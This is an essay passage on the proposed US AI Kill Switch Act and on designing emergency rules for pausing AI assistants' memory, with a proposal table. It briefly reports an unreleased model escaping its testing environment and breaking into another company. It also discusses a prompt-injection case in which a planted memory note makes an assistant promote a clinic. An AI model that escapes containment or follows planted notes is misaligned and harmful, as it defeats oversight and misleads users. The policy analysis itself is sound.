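A U.S. bill would give the federal government an emergency power over AI systems, though its sponsors had larger dangers in mind than memory. DW reported in *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its testing environment in July 2026 and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The details below come from a draft on Lieu's website dated 13 July, and the introduced version may differ.

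The bill would apply to AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the system from producing answers, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

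The Secretary of Homeland Security would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence before deciding whether such an incident had occurred. If the Secretary decided that it had, he or she could order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company would have to preserve evidence, tell users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed, which inspectors would then check. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

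An emergency order could probably restrict memory alone, though a company would have grounds to contest it. None of the listed actions is as narrow as switching off one feature. The closest, suspending an account, would take the whole assistant away from its user. The bill does mention "disabling or restricting a capability", but only among the measures the Secretary must consider when writing rules about what companies should be able to do. A company could argue that Congress deliberately left it out of the emergency power. The government could answer that an order "may include" the listed actions, which doesn't rule out others, and that stopping memory is a proportionate response to a memory fault.

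The definition of a covered incident is the bigger obstacle. One kind of covered incident is unintended conduct by the AI that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. The clinic note would have to cost its 40,000 victims an average of $2,500 each to reach the damage threshold. Another kind is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. An assistant that promotes a clinic because of a planted note arguably does that, but so does an assistant affected by almost any successful prompt injection. A court might hesitate to read the bill so broadly, because Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes the target in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) as systems that can cause "catastrophic harm".

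The leak would probably fall outside the bill, because a database that sends data to the wrong person isn't an AI system pursuing a goal. It could be covered if the losses were enormous and a court treated the database as part of the AI. One man's delusion would fall far below the bill's thresholds. The Hugging Face break-in might not have been covered either, since the bill excludes structured testing (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026).

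DW's article raises the objection that the government would still depend on private companies' cooperation. This dependence would be greater for restricting memory than for a full shutdown. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has stopped answering, but checking whether a background process is still reading old memories requires access to the provider's systems.

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July, and in late November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair on 18 November, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, the bill will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

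### Designing an emergency power over memory

No legislature or company appears to have published a plan for an emergency power over memory alone. The table's middle column describes the July text of the Kill Switch Act. The last column is an untested suggestion based on the three cases.

| Choice | AI Kill Switch Act | A possible rule for memory |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A covered incident has already occurred | Good evidence that memory is harming people, or exposing their data, across many accounts |
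| Scope | Any proportionate action, up to a full shutdown | The fewest accounts that cover the known harm; stopping reads and writes, but no deletion |
| Time limit | None | 72 hours for a provider acting alone, then 14 days at a time with a regulator's approval |
| Notice | Users learn of the order and how it might affect them, as far as practicable | The same, plus which answers or actions to check |
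| Appeal | Only the company: to the Secretary within 48 hours, and to a court within 60 days | Affected users and organisations too |
| Restoration | No rule | Tests of the repair first; then each user decides about her own memory |

Providers can already switch off their own memory features without a new law, so these rules would mostly limit that power. For regulators, the rules would create a power or narrow an existing one. The threshold for a temporary stop should also be lower than for any permanent action. A provider that suspects a leak should be able to stop memory reads before it is sure, because if it is wrong, users get less helpful answers for a few hours.

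Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary can issue an order only after an incident has occurred. That makes sense for a power that could close a service used by hundreds of millions of people, but for memory it would be too late to prevent the harm. If engineers find a fault that could show a user a stranger's diagnosis, a regulator should be able to require the company to suspend memory before that happens.

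Time limits on memory restrictions are awkward, because a leak shouldn't resume just because 72 hours have passed. One answer is to make what happens at the deadline depend on the reason for the restriction. If the regulator hasn't yet decided about a leak, memory should stay off for the affected accounts. If the dispute is about a planted brand preference, memory should come back on with the disputed note blocked. European data protection law offers a precedent for deadlines. An emergency measure that a national authority adopts without the usual cross-border procedure can last no longer than three months.

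Giving notice can help an attacker, who may reword the planted note after learning that the provider is looking for it. That could justify delaying notice for some hours while the provider searches, but not for a month, because a user may already have booked a procedure at the clinic.

Appeals matter most to people whose work depends on an assistant's memory. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company under an order can ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force while the Secretary decides. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is denied. A small travel agency whose assistant remembers every client's allergies and bookings would have no right to ask for relief. A short exemption form might be enough for the agency, provided a person reads it and the agency's memories are clean.

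Restoring memory needs its own rule because those who stop it have poor incentives when deciding when to restart it. A provider loses money while memory is off, so it may restart it too soon. A regulator gets blamed if something goes wrong after a restart but gets little credit for a prompt one, so it may wait too long. Requiring published test results before a restart would constrain both, since the provider would have to pass the tests and the regulator would need a reason to refuse once the provider had passed.

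### When an adult wants memory left on

These rules suit the clinic note and the leak, but not the man with the log. Nobody planted or exposed his memories, and he has made his wishes clear.

One reason to respect users' choices about memory is that adults are entitled to hold strange beliefs and make poor choices without a company correcting them. Another is that providers can misjudge who is at risk. In the earlier invented example of a check for users in crisis, only about 7% of warnings were correct. If a provider switched off memory after each warning, about thirteen of every fourteen people it restricted would not be in crisis, and some would lose help they relied on.

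However, his wish to keep memory on may itself be part of the illness. OpenAI already overrides a user's choice in one direction by using limited notes about suicide risk even when memory is off. If a provider may protect a user by remembering something against his wishes, it arguably should also be allowed to protect him by no longer using a memory.

It is much less clear whether a restriction would help him, because nobody has measured how much memory itself contributes to delusions. Secretly restricting memory could also make things worse. A man who believes that people around him are hiding something could take it as proof when the assistant no longer shows any memory of his log.

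A provider can help without overriding the user's choice to keep memory on. If the memory system recorded everyone's beliefs as beliefs, along with their doubts and the assistant's objections, the assistant would have less reason to treat his suspicion as fact.

People who know they are at risk could also decide in advance who may restrict the assistant's memory. Some people with bipolar disorder already write psychiatric advance directives, which set out while they are well what treatment they would accept in a crisis. With a similar memory setting, a user could name her sister as someone who may pause memory for two weeks. Any change to that arrangement would take effect only after three days, so that she couldn't cancel it at the height of an episode.

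A controlling partner could abuse such an arrangement, for example by pressing a woman to name him and then pausing the memory of the assistant helping her plan to leave. The arrangement would therefore have to let the named person pause memory but never read or delete it, tell the user about any pause at once, and give her a private way to report coercion. It would protect only people who had planned ahead. If the man has not been ill before, he has probably named nobody, and the decision about his memory stays with him.
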